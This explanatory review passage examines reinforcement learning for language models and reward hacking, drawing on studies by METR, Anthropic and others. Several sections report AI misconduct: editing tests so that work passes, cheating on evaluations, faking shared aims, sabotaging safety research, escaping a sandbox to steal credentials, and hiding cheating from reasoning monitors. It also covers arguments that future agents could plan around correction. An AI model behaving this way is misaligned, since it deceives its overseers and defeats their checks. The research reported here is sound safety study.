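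The case that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is stronger for agents. *KARL* (2026) reports on an agent trained to search for information. Each round of training raised the agent's best score, however many attempts it was allowed, and it solved some tasks it had never solved before. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on several kinds of task. Reinforcement learning didn't expand what the model could solve in pure mathematics. On questions where one search had to build on the result of another, the model solved a net four more problems after reinforcement learning and four fewer after supervised training on the same data. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits Yue and colleagues' suggestion that interaction might provide experience a model can't get from writing alone.

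*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines what reinforcement learning changes inside an answer. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed only 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the improvement.

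The base model could evidently write most of a good solution by itself. But changing 4% of the tokens may still be a large change, because each borrowed token affects everything that follows. The combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. They also kept more variety than the trained model's answers. In 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

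Some claims in this dispute rest on little evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. In its test of 30 problems, the number solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that could reconcile many of the findings. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's basic skills on problems it sometimes solves, and the model can then combine those skills on harder ones. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed about 12% of the time. The solution is new for practical purposes, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

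Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many attempts a model should be allowed. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes asking whether training changes what a model can reach in practice, whatever the method is called. By that standard, reinforcement learning sometimes creates abilities, most clearly when training is long or the model can use tools. In many shorter runs, it mainly makes existing abilities more reliable.

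Most of this research used models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which can produce results that were not in their training data. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. However, only a comparison with Astra's base model could show how much of the ability behind the proof came from reinforcement learning.

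## When the reward is not what people want

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but the person who asked for the code wants it to work. Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward measures and what its designers want. Reward hacking is exploiting that gap to get a high reward instead of doing the intended task.

The gap between the reward and what people want can matter even when an AI system doesn't cheat. In *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an AI agent that attempted a small set of real software tasks. METR found that the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. The tests covered only part of what the reviewers were looking for.

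### An agent that edits its tests

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 when all tests pass and 0 otherwise. An honest attempt to fix a bug succeeds 60% of the time, while editing the tests always works. If the agent edits the tests in a share q of its attempts, then

average reward = 0.6(1 − q) + q = 0.6 + 0.4q

share of bugs fixed = 0.6(1 − q)

As q increases, the reward rises and the agent fixes fewer bugs. At q = 1, the agent receives the maximum reward and fixes no bugs.

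DeepSeek's method of comparing answers within a group would push the agent that way. Suppose that five of eight attempts are honest and three of those pass, while the remaining three attempts edit the tests and all pass. The mean reward is 0.75, so each pass has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The honest attempts average −0.35 and the edits +0.58, so training makes editing more likely, even though most of the honest attempts passed.

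The honest attempts that fail are ordinary errors, which further training should make rarer because they earn no reward. Editing the tests earns the full reward, so further training makes it more common.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) drew this distinction in June, three months before the AI100 report appeared. It separated mistakes caused by poor training data or a weak model from harm that would remain "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data" because the objective itself is wrong. Its example was also a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up might make more mess to clean. Safe exploration, which the AI100 panel did mention, was another of the paper's five problems.

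Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases have general causes beyond careless design. One is that a robot sees only part of an office, so its reward has to rely on an imperfect view. Another is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An office where cleaners use more bleach may usually be cleaner, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.

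### Why more optimisation can make things worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured Goodhart's law for the reward models used in RLHF. Asking people to judge enough replies would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality of the replies. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on them, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the quality of its replies with the large one.

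The small model's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement in true quality, and d measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in InstructGPT's penalty. The constant α describes how quickly quality improves, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain in quality peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4.

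Part of the explanation is that the highest-scoring replies tend to be ones the reward model has overrated. But Gao and colleagues showed that simple random errors would only make true quality rise more slowly than the score. A fall in quality must have another cause, probably the reward model's loss of accuracy that InstructGPT's penalty was meant to guard against.

More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results. The penalty for drifting was less useful than its role in InstructGPT might suggest, because it had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier. The team warned that this finding could depend on their settings.

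Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is safe to optimise with a given amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M. That justifies twice the divergence, but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Data therefore buys safety slowly, at least when a model stands in for people.

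*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the scores can also diverge when a model grades replies against a written list of criteria. Some of the affected models' scores hardly fell on a general test judged by another language model. The researchers suspect that the tricks these models had learned also raised their scores on that test.

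In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues called a simplified reward unhackable if no change of policy can increase it while decreasing the true reward. They proved that if a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, a reward that distinguishes between policies at all can be unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Suppose a homeowner values three rooms equally, but the robot's reward leaves out the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen every day is worth 1 to the owner and earns the robot nothing. Cleaning only the attic on nine days out of ten is worth 0.9 to the owner and earns the robot 0.9, so the robot earns more from the policy that is worse for the owner.

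This definition counts any such disagreement, even one that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that it was conservative. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee, but an imperfect reward can still be useful.

### Flattery and cheating in released models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

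Automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, much like the new reward, it relied on whether users liked the replies. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat it as a reason not to launch.

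The flattery appeared with a newly trained version, which suggests that training caused it. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no experiment separating their effects, so its account of the role the ratings played rests on its own judgement.

METR reported in June 2025 that leading models were hacking its evaluations. It found and catalogued the cases using simple automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. METR concluded that the models were aware that users did not want them to cheat, but cheated anyway. It tested GPT-5 later that summer and found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares this figure with its own rate of 0.7% on a simpler set of tasks.

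*BAITBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark, also suggests that much of this cheating is not accidental. It examined 681 runs in which agents had taken a planted shortcut. In 43% of them, the agent had identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. Both this benchmark and METR's evaluations tested finished models, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning made the models cheat.

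To measure the effect of training, researchers need to compare models before and after it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) made this comparison for four pairs of open models in eight settings. In one setting, a customer-service agent could improve its ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. All four models exploited such flaws more often after reinforcement learning for reasoning, by 32% to 170%. The average rate quadrupled in coding tasks and rose by 43% elsewhere.

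This is good evidence that training contributes, but part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models were too weak to exploit the harder settings. Telling models not to exploit a flaw, or letting them give up on an impossible task, reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

### How reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also start to misbehave much more broadly. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments (The Decoder, *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*). The model learned to cheat, but it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research, and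 at times it only pretended to share its developers' aims (Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*).

The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not pick up the other bad behaviour. Strictly forbidding the cheating made sabotage and lying more likely. A plausible explanation is that being rewarded for cheating teaches a model to disregard orders only if it was told not to cheat.

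Jose and Stastny tested this independently on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and by the end the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then put the models in fictional situations, such as one in which a model could gain influence by framing a colleague. Cheating during training made misconduct more common. Models given the inoculating instruction behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat, and so did models trained after the team fixed the flaws in the environment.

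They also tried to change the model's view of cheating in advance, with 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model expressed this view convincingly when questioned, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

These experiments show what training causes, because the same starting model turned out differently depending on whether it could exploit the flaws. They are weaker evidence of how often a model would discover the flaws unaided, since the researchers provided hints. The remedy also may not work in other settings. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

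In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew could be exploited. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

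In tests without a clear grader, the trained model seemed well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or of the research sabotage that the 2025 study had reported. The comparison with the starting version is strong evidence that the training caused the attacks. But the team deliberately chose exploitable environments, so the result indicates what could happen without the precautions Anthropic normally takes.

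### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and can see one another's solutions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether one agent's cheating affects the rest. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

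Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Some of the effect came from the stated rule for acceptance. When single agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent cheat.

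Even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent was more effective if it came early. Among agents who had been warned, 20% cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would also reduce the gap between the reward and the task.

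Vaid's experiments provide causal evidence about the effect of seeing a cheat. They cannot show what training causes, because the models' weights never changed. The effect was also limited in some ways. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% when there had been no earlier cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

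Developers can also look for cheating in a model's written reasoning, as METR did, but penalizing the model for what they find is risky. Vaid cites earlier research in which agents trained with such a penalty kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

### Rewards grounded in the world

David Silver, first author on the AlphaGo papers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want future agents to learn mainly from their own experience. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they propose basing rewards on measurable facts about the world, such as costs, exam results or energy consumption. A neural network would combine these signals according to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and training would adjust the network accordingly,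 so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

This differs from ordinary RLHF because the agent would get most of its reward from the consequences of its actions, not from a prediction of what people would like. It also offers a way to correct a poor reward during training. Silver and Sutton presented it as a sketch of one possible approach.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that every such signal can be exploited. An agent could raise the user's step count by attaching their tracker to a paint shaker. If satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent could pressure the user to report more of it. He argues that adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every available mixture leads to dangerous behaviour in a sufficiently capable agent.

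Developers can usually switch off a misbehaving system, change its reward and try again. Byrnes accepts that this works now, but expects it to fail once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. He also thinks the good behaviour of current language models is a poor guide to how the agents that Silver and Sutton describe would behave, because that behaviour comes mostly from human text. Those agents would get their motives almost entirely from the reward. Limiting them to short-term goals might make them safer, but they would lose the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

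Silver had suggested on a DeepMind podcast that a system told to make paperclips would change course when people showed distress, though he didn't claim to have the answers and said much research remained. Byrnes responds that an agent could also reduce signs of distress by controlling or altering the people who show them.

One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build highly capable systems, and that the solution would also provide tools for alignment. Byrnes answered that companies would probably soon fix the dishonesty of models such as OpenAI's o3 without new ideas, and that he was worried about later systems. He was too optimistic about language models. Qi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the industry still had no general solution to reward hacking.

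His claim about future agents is harder to judge. He supports it with examples, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that an imperfect reward can favour a worse policy, but not that the result will be catastrophic. The GPT-4o update offers some support to each side. Silver and Sutton would use user feedback to correct mistakes, but in this case a reward based on user feedback probably helped to cause a mistake. However, people noticed within days, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version because GPT-4o did nothing to prevent it.
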